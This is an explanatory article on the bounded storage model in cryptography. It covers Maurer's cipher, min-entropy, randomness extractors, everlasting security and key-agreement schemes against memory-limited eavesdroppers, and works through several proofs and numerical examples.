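# The bounded storage model: security against adversaries with unlimited computation and limited memory

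## Security that rests on limited memory

The bounded storage model is a cryptographic model in which the adversary has unlimited computing power but can store only a fixed number of bits. Ueli Maurer proposed it in 1992. In its simplest form, two parties, Alice and Bob, communicate over a public channel while an eavesdropper, Eve, listens. More random data passes over the channel than Eve can store, and Alice and Bob then build a secret from pieces of it that she could not have known to save. Cryptographers have since used the same limit to construct encryption, key agreement between strangers, message authentication, and oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver gets one of a sender's two messages and the sender does not learn which. A quantum version of the model limits the adversary's quantum memory instead. Many of the security proofs do not rely on unproved assumptions about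 how hard a computation is, which is unusual in cryptography.

### Computational and unconditional security

Maurer (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Cryptography*, explains that a cipher can resist attack for two different reasons. Computational security holds only if the adversary lacks the computing power to solve some problem. Many public-key systems, for example, can be broken by anyone who can quickly factor large numbers or compute discrete logarithms, and a large enough quantum computer could do both. Unconditional security holds even against an adversary with infinite computing power, because the data the adversary sees do not contain the information she wants.

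Nobody has proved that the problems behind the ciphers in daily use are hard. Dodis, Quach and Wichs note in *Speak Much, Remember Little* (2023) that an unconditional proof of security against an eavesdropper with limited computing time would imply P ≠ NP, the open conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

Unconditional security still depends on assumptions. In *Optimal Randomizer Efficiency in the Bounded-Storage Model*, Dziembowski and Maurer (2004) list four behind almost every practical system: people can generate random keys, those keys are independent of anything the adversary knows, the adversary's computing resources are bounded, and a certain problem is too hard for those resources. An unconditionally secure system drops only the last two, but it may add an assumption about the physical world, such as that a channel is noisy.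 In the bounded storage model, the added assumption is that Eve's memory is limited.

### The one-time pad and Shannon's theorem

The oldest unconditionally secure cipher is the one-time pad, which Gilbert Vernam patented in 1919 for punched-tape telegraphs. Alice and Bob share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message. Alice combines the message and key by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. Bob XORs the resulting ciphertext with the same key to recover the message. For example, the message 1011 and the key 0110 give the ciphertext 1101.

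Eve, who sees the ciphertext 1101, can try all sixteen keys. Each key gives a different one of the sixteen possible messages, and the keys were equally likely, so the ciphertext doesn't change how likely she should think each message is. Unlimited computation therefore doesn't help her. Reyzin points out in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* that Alice needs a new key for each message, because if she encrypts two messages with the same key, Eve can XOR the ciphertexts, which cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the messages.

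The drawback is the length of the key, and Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that no perfect cipher can avoid it. A cipher is perfect if its ciphertext reveals nothing about the message, and such a cipher needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. If some message could not have produced the ciphertext Alice sends under any key, Eve can rule that message out, and the cipher is not perfect. So every message must be a possible decryption of that ciphertext. Each key decrypts it to only one message, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. For example, if Alice sends four-bit messages under a three-bit key, Eve can try all eight keys, get at most eight candidates, and eliminate at least half of the sixteen possible messages.

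Shannon's theorem concerns a one-way message from Alice to Bob, but Dziembowski and Maurer cite a later result that extends the bound to parties who exchange any number of messages, even on a channel that Eve cannot tamper with.

### Why strangers cannot agree on a secret

Suppose Alice and Bob start with no key. In the 1976 paper that introduced public-key cryptography, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman observed that a public-key system cannot be unconditionally secure, because the public information determines the secret and an adversary with enough computing power can search for it.

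Their argument has an apparent gap, and in 2017 a scheme by the name of Guess Again tried to slip through it. Its designers submitted it to the US standards agency NIST as a candidate for quantum-resistant encryption. Bob's decryption was right only somewhat more than half the time, so the public information no longer fixed the message uniquely. Panny (2020), in *Guess what?!*, closed the gap. Eve runs through every random choice Alice could have made while encrypting a 0, does the same for a 1, counts how often each produces the ciphertext she saw, and picks the likelier bit. No method of telling the two apart from the ciphertext beats this one, and that includes Bob's own decryption with the secret key. (Panny had also broken the actual scheme with a short script, about three hours after NIST published the submissions.)

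A similar attack works on conversations of any length. Eve records everything that Alice and Bob say. She then lists every sequence of private random choices that would have led Alice to send the same messages in reply to Bob's, picks one at random, and computes the key Alice would hold if she had made those choices. Alice's and Bob's private choices were independent at the start, and only the conversation, which Eve has in full, has linked them since. The choices Eve picks therefore have the same statistical relation to Bob's as Alice's real choices do, so Eve's key matches Bob's just as often as Alice's does. Maurer's general bound is that the key can hold no more bits of uncertainty than the information Alice and Bob share at the start, which is zero for strangers.

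For this attack, Eve needs enormous computing power to make the list and enough memory to hold the record. Ordinary public-key cryptography relies on the list taking too long to make. The bounded storage model allows her unlimited time but makes the record too long for her to store.

### Sending more than Eve can keep

Let $n$ be the number of bits of memory each honest party has, $m$ the number the adversary has, and $k$ the length in bits of the long public stream. The interesting case is $n < m < k$ with $n$ far smaller than $m$, where Eve has much more memory than Alice and Bob but not enough to store the whole stream.

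In 1997 Cachin and Maurer, in *Unconditional Security Against Memory-Bounded Adversaries*, described two ways to exploit Eve's limited memory. If Alice and Bob already share a short key, they can use it to select a small set of positions in the stream and save the bits at those positions as the stream goes by. Eve has to decide what to save without knowing the positions, and she can't go back once the stream has ended. Alice and Bob turn their saved bits into a one-time pad much longer than the key. If they share no key, each saves the bits at a random set of positions. After the stream has ended, they tell each other which positions they chose and use the bits they both saved. Eve hears the positions too, but by then she can no longer save the bits.

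Neither scheme contradicts Shannon, because his theorem applies to an Eve who has everything except the key, and here she also lacks most of the stream. Cachin and Maurer give three physical reasons why an eavesdropper might not know everything: limited memory, noise on her channel, and the disturbance caused by measuring a quantum signal.

How far to trust the limit on Eve's memory is debatable. *Keyless secrecy against bounded adversaries* (2026) classes a storage bound as a resource bound rather than a hardness assumption, but adds that it is a claim about Eve's apparatus that Alice and Bob cannot verify and may be unable to enforce. The objection is fair, but Alice and Bob cannot verify that factoring is hard either, and the two assumptions fail in different ways. A single clever algorithm, which Eve may already know, can break a hardness assumption without her spending anything. To exceed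 a storage bound, she has to buy more storage, and Cachin and Maurer argue that its cost grows in proportion to its size, which makes it possible to estimate reasonably well how much she can afford.

### Measuring what Eve has lost

A security proof has to quantify what Eve does not know about the stream. Counting the stream bits missing from her memory is not enough, because she can read the entire stream, compute any function of it, and save the $m$-bit result. For example, if she saves only the XOR of the first two bits, she knows nothing about either bit alone, but if Alice and Bob use that XOR as their key, she knows the key.

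The right measure is min-entropy. For a random value $X$ it is

$$H_\infty(X) = -\log_2 \max_x \Pr[X = x],$$

that is, minus the base-2 logarithm of the chance of guessing the value at the first try. A uniformly random string of $k$ bits has min-entropy $k$. Shannon's more familiar entropy is an average, and averages can mislead here. Take a password that is "1234" half the time and otherwise one of $2^{20}$ equally likely strings. Its Shannon entropy is 11 bits, which sounds tolerable, but its min-entropy is 1 bit, and an attacker gets in at the first attempt half the time.

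Storing $m$ bits about a uniform $k$-bit string reduces the string's min-entropy by only about $m$ bits. Cachin and Maurer prove that, for any $r > 0$, the string retains at least $k - m - r$ bits of min-entropy, except with probability at most $2^{-r}$.

*Proof.* Eve's memory has at most $2^m$ possible contents. Call a content $z$ rare if its probability is below $2^{-m-r}$; all the rare contents together have probability below $2^m \cdot 2^{-m-r} = 2^{-r}$. For any other $z$ and any string $x$,

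$$\Pr[X = x \mid Z = z] \le \frac{\Pr[X = x]}{\Pr[Z = z]} \le \frac{2^{-k}}{2^{-m-r}} = 2^{-(k-m-r)}. \qquad \blacksquare$$

The proof never mentions how Eve computed $z$, and this is where her unlimited computing power drops out of the picture.

Suppose, for example, that $k = 10$, $m = 4$ and $r = 2$. There are 1,024 possible strings and 16 possible memory contents. If Eve saves the first four bits, each memory content is consistent with 64 strings, so she guesses the whole string with probability 1/64, and 6 bits of min-entropy remain. The bound guarantees only 4 bits, except with probability at most 1/4.

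The exceptional case exists because Eve can gamble. She might reserve fifteen of her sixteen possible memory contents for fifteen particular strings and use the sixteenth to mean "none of these". With probability 15/1,024, about 1.5 percent, she then knows the string completely and its min-entropy is zero. Otherwise she has one guess among the remaining 1,009 strings. Her overall chance of guessing right is still 16/1,024, or 1/64, as before. Dodis and colleagues use a version of min-entropy that averages the guessing chance over Eve's memory contents. Under that version, the loss is at most $m$ bits, with no correction for $r$.

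At realistic sizes the correction makes little difference. Dziembowski and Maurer give a petabit ($10^{15}$ bits) as an example of how much Eve might be able to store. If the stream is two petabits long and $r = 100$, at least $10^{15} - 100$ bits of min-entropy remain, except with probability $2^{-100}$.

### From partial ignorance to a key

Eve's uncertainty about the whole stream doesn't guarantee that any particular bit is secret. In the small example, 6 bits of min-entropy could mean that she knows four of the ten bits for certain and nothing about the other six. She would then know a randomly chosen bit 40 percent of the time. Alice and Bob need a way to derive a short key from the stream about which she knows almost nothing.

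A randomness extractor is a function that takes a long, partly known string and a short random seed and returns a shorter, almost perfectly random string. In the definition that Dodis and colleagues use, whenever the input has at least $\alpha$ bits of min-entropy from Eve's point of view, the output must be within statistical distance $\varepsilon$ of uniform, even if Eve sees the seed. No test, however much computation it uses, can then tell the output from truly random bits with an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$.

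Alice and Bob need the seed because if they applied a fixed function to the stream, Eve could apply it too as the data went by and save the short output. The seed chooses the function, and Eve must not know it until she has finished storing data from the stream.

A simple extractor uses a random subset of the ten positions as its seed and outputs the XOR of the bits there. Suppose Eve has stored four bits, each the XOR of some subset. Combining them gives her the XOR of at most 16 subsets. There are 1,024 possible seeds, so the probability that she knows the key bit is at most 1/64, and for every other seed her guess is no better than a coin toss. Saving four plain bits is a special case of this strategy, so the earlier 40 percent falls to under 2 percent. If Eve stores functions other than XORs, the guarantee is similar but weaker.

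In general, extractors built from random hash functions produce $\ell$ output bits whenever

$$\alpha \ge \ell + 2\log_2(1/\varepsilon).$$

An input with 328 bits of min-entropy therefore yields a 128-bit key at distance $2^{-100}$ from uniform. Cryptographers also call this step privacy amplification.

The ten-bit extractor would not work at full size because its seed is as long as the stream and it reads about half of the stream's bits, whereas Alice and Bob have a short key and little memory. They need extractors that read only a few positions. Cachin and Maurer first sample a random subset of positions, then hash the bits found there. This works because, with high probability, the subset contains a share of the stream's min-entropy roughly proportional to its size.

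### Everlasting security

With computational security, Eve can record a ciphertext today and wait. If a better algorithm or a faster machine arrives in twenty years, or if someone leaks the key, she can read the old message. In the bounded storage model she can also record the ciphertext, since it is short, but the stream used to make the one-time pad no longer exists anywhere.

Aumann, Ding and Rabin (2002) formalized this property in *Everlasting security in the bounded storage model*. Everlasting security is secrecy that survives even if Eve later gains unlimited memory and computation and learns the key. The storage bound has to hold only during the transmission. A key leaked afterward tells her which positions mattered, but she can use only what she stored about them at the time.

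Proofs account for this by giving Eve the key. In Dziembowski and Maurer's definition, Eve sees the stream, applies any function with at most $2^m$ possible outputs, loses access to the stream, and then receives the key that Alice and Bob shared. The scheme is secure if, with overwhelming probability, their new and longer key still looks almost uniform to her. An extractor's output must also look almost uniform to someone who knows the seed, so a secure scheme of this type amounts to an extractor whose seed is the shared key. The definition has changed little since. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) also gives the adversary the key at the last step, and before then lets her consult all earlier outputs without counting them against her storage.

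### The traditional and the streaming version

Cryptographers have used the name "bounded storage model" for two different settings. In the traditional version, someone broadcasts a long random string once. In the streaming version, the parties may send each other several long streams, and everyone has limited memory throughout. Dodis and colleagues distinguish the two on four points. A "long" round is one that carries more than $m$ bits, which is more than Eve can store.

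| | Traditional version | Streaming version |
|---|---|---|
| Long rounds | One, at the very start | Any number, in either direction |
| Content of the stream | Uniformly random bits | Random or not, as the protocol requires |
| What Alice and Bob may read | At most $n$ positions, which they choose in advance | The whole stream, bit by bit, within $n$ bits of memory |
| Eve's working memory | Unlimited, but she keeps only $m$ bits when the stream ends; unlimited again afterwards | $m$ bits throughout |

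In the streaming version, a party can compute the XOR of all $k$ bits with a single bit of memory, by updating a running total as each bit arrives. The traditional version forbids this because it requires reading every position. However, the traditional version allows Eve more than the streaming version does. She may store the entire stream in unlimited temporary memory and study it for as long as she likes before reducing it to $m$ bits. In the streaming version, she never has that temporary memory.

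On every point, then, the traditional version makes the task harder for Alice and Bob or easier for Eve. A key agreement protocol that is secure in the traditional version is therefore also secure in the streaming version, where Alice sends the random string herself as her first message. Oblivious transfer needs more care, because Alice may be the adversary and could send a string that is not random.

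The reverse does not hold, because some newer encryption schemes depend on Eve's lack of a scratchpad and have no counterpart in the traditional version. Impossibility results do not carry over automatically either. An earlier proof rules out key agreement between strangers once $m$ exceeds roughly $n^2$, but only if they use a single long round. Dodis and colleagues noticed this restriction and went far past the limit by using many long rounds.

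## Maurer's 1992 cipher and its unproved step

The first cipher in the bounded storage model belongs to the traditional version and is for parties who already share a short key. In *A Provably-Secure Strongly-Randomized Cipher*, Maurer (1991) proved the cipher secure if Eve reads only part of the public random string, and he published a fuller account in 1992. He conjectured, but could not prove, that it is also secure if Eve reads the whole string and stores a limited amount of information about it.

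### Book ciphers and the Rip van Winkle cipher

A key that points into a public text is an old idea. In the book ciphers of spy stories, Alice and Bob own copies of the same book, and their key is a page number and the position of a letter on that page. The text that follows the letter serves as the pad. If Eve owns the book too, she can try every starting point until the ciphertext decrypts to readable text. Dziembowski and Maurer point out that there are only as many keys as letters in the book, so this search was tedious but feasible even before machines could read print.

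In 1985 James Massey and Ingemar Ingemarsson proposed replacing the book with a stream of random bits. In their Rip van Winkle cipher, Alice interleaves a stream of random bits with a stream of message bits, each XORed with one of the random bits. One stream lags behind the other by a delay only Alice and Bob know. Bob holds back the earlier stream by the same delay and XORs the two to recover the message.

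Wagner, Putter and Cain (1987), in *Large-Scale Randomization Techniques*, note that the delay is the only secret and that encryption takes one XOR per bit. The cipher also has a proved lower bound on the work needed to break it. If the longest possible delay is $N$ bits, Eve needs at least $2\sqrt{N}$ comparisons on average to find the actual delay.

Unfortunately, Bob's wait grows with $N$ and Eve's guaranteed work only with $\sqrt{N}$. Suppose each stream carries a gigabit per second and the longest delay is $10^{18}$ bits. Bob may have to wait 32 years for his message, while the bound guarantees only that Eve needs two billion comparisons, which a computer can do in seconds. (Washington Irving's Rip van Winkle slept for twenty years.)

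### How Maurer's cipher works

Maurer's cipher lets Alice and Bob go straight to the random bits they need, and it uses several starting points instead of one. The public string is an array of $J$ rows, each with $T$ random bits, so its length is $k = JT$. To encrypt a message of $\ell$ bits:

1. Alice and Bob take their shared key, which consists of one random starting point for each row. Writing it down takes $J \log_2 T$ bits.
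2. From each row they read $\ell$ consecutive bits, beginning at the starting point. A segment that reaches the end of its row continues from the beginning of the same row.
3. They write the $J$ segments under one another and XOR each column. The result is the keystream, which has $\ell$ bits.
4. They use the keystream as a one-time pad for the message.

Here is a toy array with $J = 3$ and $T = 8$. The key is (2, 5, 7), the message has two bits, and the selected bits are in bold.

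| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | **0** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0** | **1** | 0 |
| Row 3 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** |

The segments are 10, 01 and 01. The last one starts at position 7 and wraps around to position 0. The first column gives 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 = 1 and the second gives 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, so the keystream is 10. If the message is 11, Alice sends 01.

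In this toy example, a nine-bit key protects only two bits of message, which is worse than a one-time pad. But the key's length depends on the number and length of the rows, not on the length of the message, so with long rows a short key can protect a very long message.

The cipher uses several rows because a single row would amount to a book cipher. Dziembowski and Maurer observe that if Eve had half of that row, she would learn about half the message on average. With $J$ rows, she needs every bit in a column to compute the corresponding keystream bit. If she lacks even one, the keystream bit is as likely to be 0 as 1.

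### What Eve can learn by reading part of the array

Suppose Eve reads $M$ bits of the array, a fraction $\delta = M/k$. She may pick them one at a time, using the ciphertext, the bits she has already read, and anything she knows about the message. Maurer's theorem is that, except with probability at most

$$\ell\,\delta^J,$$

the ciphertext and the bits she has read tell her nothing about the message that she didn't know before.

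Even if Eve already knew every bit of the message but one, she would learn literally nothing about the last bit. The cipher falls short of Shannon's perfect secrecy only because she has a small chance of getting lucky, and allowing that chance is enough to make a short key possible.

Maurer gives an example with an array of 50 rows of $10^{20}$ bits each, a message of one gigabit ($2^{30}$ bits), and a key of about 3,320 bits. Alice and Bob each read 50 array bits for every message bit. If Eve reads a quarter of the array, or $1.25 \cdot 10^{21}$ bits, her chance of learning anything is at most $2^{30} \cdot (1/4)^{50} = 2^{-70}$, which is less than $10^{-21}$.

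The guarantee weakens quickly as Eve reads more. If she reads half of the same array, her chance is at most about one in a million. If she reads two thirds, the formula gives a number above 1, which guarantees nothing. Increasing the number of rows to 100 brings her chance at two thirds below three in a billion, but doubles the length of the key.

The obstacle is the size of the array, which in Maurer's example holds $5 \cdot 10^{21}$ bits, or 625 exabytes, to protect a message of 128 megabytes.

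### The proof

If Eve knows the message, she can XOR it with the ciphertext to get the keystream. To test a candidate key, she needs to have read all $J$ array bits in at least one of the columns that the key selects. She XORs these bits and rules the key out if the result differs from the corresponding keystream bit. Maurer calls this a consistency check. Here, a key is checkable if Eve has read enough positions to perform at least one check on it.

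If the real key is not checkable, Eve has learned nothing about the message. Every column of the real key then contains at least one bit that she has not read, and no array bit belongs to two columns. The keystream bits are therefore independent and uniformly random to her, as a one-time pad requires. This remains true even if she learns the key after she has finished reading.

It remains to count the checkable keys. Let $M_j$ be the number of bits Eve has read in row $j$. She can form $M_1 M_2 \cdots M_J$ combinations that contain one bit from each row. Each combination could be the first column of one key, the second column of another, and so on up to the $\ell$-th, so it allows a check of exactly $\ell$ keys. For a fixed total $M$, the product is largest when she reads equally many bits in every row. Hence at most $\ell (M/J)^J$ keys are checkable, out of $T^J$ in all, and

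$$\frac{\ell\,(M/J)^J}{T^J} = \ell\left(\frac{M}{JT}\right)^J = \ell\,\delta^J.$$

Suppose Eve reads the twelve bits in the even-numbered positions of the toy array. She can check the first keystream bit for the 64 keys whose starting points are all even, and the second for the 64 keys whose starting points are all odd. That makes 128 of the 512 keys, or one quarter, which is the most the formula allows. If she reads the first four positions of each row instead, she can check only 101 keys, because she can check both bits for 27 of them. The key (2, 5, 7) mixes even and odd starting points, so if Eve read the even positions, she learns nothing about the message.

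The same count explains the square root in the Rip van Winkle cipher, which has only one row. With $M$ random bits and $\ell$ bits of the other stream, Eve can test at most $\ell M$ delays. To cover all $N$ delays with the fewest bits, she reads $\sqrt{N}$ bits of each stream, $2\sqrt{N}$ in total.

Eve does no better by choosing each position in light of what she has already seen than by fixing them all in advance. Until she completes a column of the real key, the ciphertext and the bits she has read are independent coin tosses whichever key is the real one, so she can't use them to find it. Once she completes a column, she has already succeeded. Her chance of completing one is therefore the same as if she had been reading noise unrelated to the key, and no choice of $M$ positions makes more than a fraction $\ell\delta^J$ of the keys checkable.

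Maurer's 1991 outline of the proof overstates this step by assigning every uncheckable key exactly its original probability, $1/T^J$, whatever Eve has seen. This is wrong, for example, when there is one row of two bits and Eve already knows the one-bit message. If she reads the first bit and it doesn't fit the ciphertext, the key must point to the second bit, and the probability of that key rises from 1/2 to 1. The theorem still holds because it needs only the overall chance that Eve ever makes the real key checkable.

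### From a limit on reading to a limit on memory

In this form, the cipher relies on a limit on Eve's computing effort. Each bit she reads takes at least one step, so she cannot attack an array that is too large for her to read, and security does not depend on an unproved claim that some problem is hard. However, Maurer acknowledged that reading a random bit took about as much effort as generating one, so whoever made the array would have to work about as hard as Eve would to break the cipher.

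The cipher would therefore be practical only if the random bits already existed or were very easy to produce. Maurer suggested using the surface of the moon, a radio source in deep space, or identical copies of a very complicated quasi-crystal (a solid whose atoms are ordered but never repeat in a regular pattern). Dziembowski and Maurer later called the moon a "somewhat unrealistic but illustrative" example. They also warned that the theorem's assumption of perfectly random public bits may be unrealistic. Maurer also suggested shrinking the array and making each bit harder to obtain, by using a function whose difficulty the designer can control. The function would not have to be one-way (easy to compute but infeasible to invert).

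His other modification led to the bounded storage model. The array is broadcast once, before Alice sends the ciphertext, rather than left where anyone can consult it. A satellite could broadcast it, or Alice could send it as a burst of random data over the insecure channel she uses for the message. By the time the ciphertext arrives, Eve has only what she stored, so the fraction $\delta$ is now $m/k$, her memory divided by the length of the stream. The stream has to be only somewhat longer than her memory, even if she has unlimited computing power.

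In *Provably Unbreakable Hyper-Encryption In the Limited Access Model* (2005), Michael Rabin, one of the three cryptographers who formalized everlasting security, describes making such a broadcast with satellites that beam down 100 gigabytes of random data per second. He acknowledges that the satellites would be very expensive, that no satellite of the time could transmit that fast, and that storage was getting cheaper so quickly that it might not limit Eve for long. At a dollar per gigabyte, recording the whole stream would have cost her about $3 billion a year.

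Rabin proposed returning to a limit on what Eve can read. In his system, tens of thousands of volunteers' computers generate pages of random data, for example from the noise of a cheap radio plugged into the microphone port. The key tells Alice and Bob which pages to download, and they XOR the pages in groups of 30 to make one-time pads. Each computer sends a page at most twice and then destroys it, so if Eve has downloaded a page, Alice and Bob can't both have it. If she monitors 5,000 of 25,000 computers, her chance of seeing all 30 pages in a group is about $10^{-21}$. But this replaces the assumption about her memory with one about how much of the network she can watch.

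### The gap in the proof

Maurer's proof limits the number of bits Eve accesses as well as the number she stores, as Aumann and Rabin (1999) point out in *Information Theoretically Secure Communication in the Limited Storage Space Model*. The theorem therefore does not cover an Eve who hears the whole broadcast and stores a function of it.

This matters even if she stores only raw bits, because her choice of bits could depend on the rest of the array. For instance, she could keep the first bit of a row if the XOR of the whole row is 0, and the second bit if it is 1. She can then work out the XOR of the other bits in the row from the position and value of the bit she kept, so those other bits are no longer independent coin tosses.

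Storing functions can help Eve more directly. Take two rows of two bits, $a_0, a_1$ and $b_0, b_1$, and a one-bit message. There are four keys, and the keystream bit is $a_0 \oplus b_0$, $a_0 \oplus b_1$, $a_1 \oplus b_0$ or $a_1 \oplus b_1$. If Eve stores two raw bits, she does best by keeping one from each row, which gives her the keystream bit for one key in four. If she stores two of the XORs instead, she has it for two keys. Three raw bits also cover only two keys, but three XORs cover all four, because XORing them together gives the fourth, so she breaks the cipher completely with only three bits of storage for a four-bit array.

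So the bound $\ell\delta^J$ is false for an Eve who can store functions. With two stored bits, the bound is 1/4, but she succeeds for half the keys. This trick is harmless at full size because it saves her only $J - 1$ bits of memory, or 49 bits out of more than $10^{21}$ in Maurer's example. She may have better tricks, though, and a proof has to cover every function she might choose. Even for this four-bit array, there are 65,536 functions with a one-bit result.

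Functions can also give Eve partial information. Suppose there are two rows of three bits, and for each row she stores whichever value, 0 or 1, occurs more often. That value agrees with any given bit of the row three times out of four. She can therefore guess the keystream bit correctly with probability

$$\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac34 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14 = 62.5\%,$$

whichever of the nine keys Alice and Bob are using. One raw bit from each row would give her certainty for one key and a coin toss for the other eight, or 55.6 percent on average.

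Maurer's proof cannot handle this Eve. It counts the keys that a set of positions lets her check, but the majority value of a row does not correspond to any single position. The proof also splits the outcomes into a rare case where Eve learns something and a common case where she learns nothing, whereas here she learns a little about the keystream under every key. A proof that covers stored functions has to show that this information is negligible.

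Maurer conjectured that a result similar to the theorem would hold even against an adversary that stores functions of the random bits, and Dziembowski and Maurer eventually proved such a result for essentially the same cipher.

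## Encryption with a short shared key

The first proof of security against an Eve who stores any function of the stream came in 1997, for Cachin and Maurer's scheme of sampling the stream and hashing the sample, not for Maurer's cipher. The proof left Eve about a one in 10,000 chance of learning something. Over the next seven years, cryptographers made that chance negligible while keeping the key short and the stream only moderately longer than Eve's memory.

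### From the stream to a sample

Cachin and Maurer had to show that a random sample of the stream is about as unpredictable to Eve, per bit, as the whole stream. This step connects the min-entropy bound for the whole stream to the final hashing.

If Eve stores 60 percent of the stream as raw bits, she also has about 60 percent of a large random sample. Her knowledge of the sample is less obvious if she stores functions of the bits. Suppose she divides the stream into pairs of bits and stores the XOR of each pair, which halves the stream's min-entropy. A small random sample rarely includes both bits of a pair, and she knows nothing about either bit on its own, so she knows proportionally less about the sample than about the stream. The danger is that some other stored function could give her proportionally more information about typical samples than about the stream.

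Noam Nisan and David Zuckerman had already proved a lemma that rules this out, and Vadhan later sharpened it in *Constructing Locally Computable Extractors and Cryptosystems in the Bounded-Storage Model* (2004). Each bit of the stream contributes $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of its actual value given Eve's memory and all earlier bits. A bit that is fully predictable from that information contributes 0, and a coin toss contributes 1. In the example with pairs, the first bit of each pair contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. For every possible stream, the contributions add up to at least the min-entropy, so a representative sample of positions has a share of the total roughly proportional to its size.

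Alice and Bob can't choose the positions independently, because writing down a billion of them would require a key gigabytes long. Cachin and Maurer use two random numbers, $a$ and $b$, and take the positions $b$, $a + b$, $2a + b$ and so on, in a finite arithmetic that wraps around. In a stream of seven bits numbered 0 to 6, for example, $a = 3$ and $b = 2$ give the positions 2, 5, 1, 4 and so on. Such positions are pairwise independent, meaning that knowing one of them doesn't help predict another, except that the two differ. The key needs only $2\log_2 k$ bits.

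### A day of satellite broadcast

Cachin and Maurer give an example in which a satellite broadcasts random bits at 16 gigabits per second for one day, about $1.5 \cdot 10^{15}$ bits in all. Eve can store 100 terabytes, or $8.8 \cdot 10^{14}$ bits, which is 59 percent of the stream. Alice and Bob share a key of 102 bits. They use it to select 1.7 billion positions from the stream and end up with a new pad of about 6 megabytes. Eve knows less than $10^{-20}$ of a bit about the pad, except with probability about $10^{-4}$.

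The two parties each need 10 gigabytes of storage, mostly for the list of positions. If they can compute the positions a minute ahead instead of storing the whole list, about 200 megabytes is enough. After the broadcast, one of them has to announce the hash function, which takes 197 megabytes. The function need not be secret, because Eve can no longer use it to choose which parts of the broadcast to store. They can set aside a small part of the pad as the next day's key, so the original 102 bits last indefinitely.

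The weak point is the error of $10^{-4}$. If Alice and Bob ran the system every day, the proof would allow a failure about once every 27 years, with no limit on what Eve learns that day. The error is this large because the positions are chosen with only pairwise independence. This guarantees a much slower decline in the probability of an unrepresentative sample as the sample grows than full independence, which would make it fall exponentially. Cutting the error by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many positions, so an error of $10^{-7}$ would require about $1.7 \cdot 10^{15}$ positions, more than the stream contains.

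### Small errors and long keys

In 1999 Aumann and Rabin removed the large error with a simpler scheme. The key is a list of independently chosen positions, and the XOR of the stream bits at those positions gives one bit of the pad. The error falls exponentially with the length of the list.

A message needs more than one bit of pad. There were two ways to get more, each with a serious drawback. In one, Aumann and Rabin kept the same list and used a fresh stream for every bit. According to Dziembowski and Maurer, the security proof for this method holds if Eve stores at most about 20 percent of each stream. If Eve has a petabit of memory, each pad bit therefore requires five petabits of stream. At 100 gigabits per second, a 10-gigabit pad would take 16 million years.

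As an alternative, Aumann and colleagues proposed using one stream with a separate list of positions for each pad bit, which makes the key very long. If each list has 100 positions in a stream of $10^{15}$ bits, it takes 5,000 bits to write down, so the key is 5,000 times as long as the pad.

To send a single message, Alice and Bob would do better to use such a key directly as a one-time pad. The shared key is useful here only if they can reuse it many times. Ding and Rabin (2002), in *Hyper-encryption and everlasting security*, proved that they can. In their model, Eve stores something about the first stream, captures the first ciphertext, and then sees the first message. She uses all of this to decide what to store about the second stream, and so on. After the last ciphertext, she also receives the key. The last message is still secret, and the number of messages Alice and Bob can safely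 send under one key is exponential in the security parameter, which sets the length of each list.

### A pad much longer than the key

Dziembowski and Maurer proved that Alice and Bob can use a short key and a single stream to make a long pad even if Eve stores a fixed fraction of that stream. Until then, this had been unclear. Their scheme is essentially Maurer's 1992 cipher, with slightly longer rows so that segments never wrap around.

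Suppose Eve has to guess one bit of the pad after learning the key and all the earlier pad bits. Whatever she has in memory determines a guessing rule, and since her memory has $2^m$ possible contents, she has at most $2^m$ rules. Dziembowski and Maurer show that any one rule does noticeably better than a coin toss on at most about one in $2^{0.09k}$ of the possible streams. If Eve can store 8 percent of the stream, then all her rules together work on at most a fraction

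$$2^{0.08k} \cdot 2^{-0.09k} = 2^{-0.01k}$$

of the streams. For the other streams, it would not help her even if an oracle told her the best thing to store.

A single rule rarely works because the cipher XORs bits from many rows. In the earlier example with rows of three bits, Eve kept the majority value of each row. With one row she would guess the pad bit correctly 75 percent of the time, and with two rows 62.5 percent, so the second row halved her advantage over a coin toss. Dziembowski and Maurer prove that, for nearly all streams, at least half of the rows cut the advantage of any given rule at least in half. With $J$ rows, this leaves an advantage of at most about $2^{-J/2}$ on each pad bit. The statistical distance of the whole $\ell$-bit pad from uniform is then at most

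$$\ell \cdot 2^{-J/2}.$$

In one example, Eve can store a petabit, and a source emits 100 gigabits per second for about a day and a half. The stream forms an array of 125 rows of about $10^{14}$ bits each. From a key of about 6,000 bits, Alice and Bob derive a pad of 10 gigabits whose distance from uniform is less than $2^{-29}$. They each read $1.25 \cdot 10^{12}$ bits of the stream and XOR each bit into the pad as it arrives, so they never have to store the bits they read.

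Alice and Bob can improve security by dividing the same stream into 267 shorter rows. The distance then falls below $2^{-100}$, and the key grows only to about 12,000 bits. A similar improvement would be impossible in Cachin and Maurer's system.

The eight percent limit is for practical parameters. Dziembowski and Maurer also prove that the scheme stays secure if Eve stores any fixed fraction below 100 percent, but this requires quite a large number of rows, and they describe the result as mainly theoretical.

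*On the Semantic Security in the General Bounded Storage Model* (Moltafet, Sadjadpour and Rezki, 2024) offers a simpler proof for Maurer's original version with the wrap-around, against an Eve who stores 45 percent of the stream. One of its lemmas needs repair because it counts zeros and ones over the whole array. If half the rows contain only zeros and the other half only ones, the array is balanced overall, but every key gives the same pad bit. Counting row by row fixes this particular problem.

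### Keys as extractor seeds

Each scheme so far had its own, rather intricate proof. Lu (2004), in *Encryption against Storage-Bounded Adversaries from On-Line Strong Extractors*, replaced these proofs with the general theorem that any extractor whose output looks random even to someone who knows the seed gives everlasting security when Alice and Bob use their shared key as the seed.

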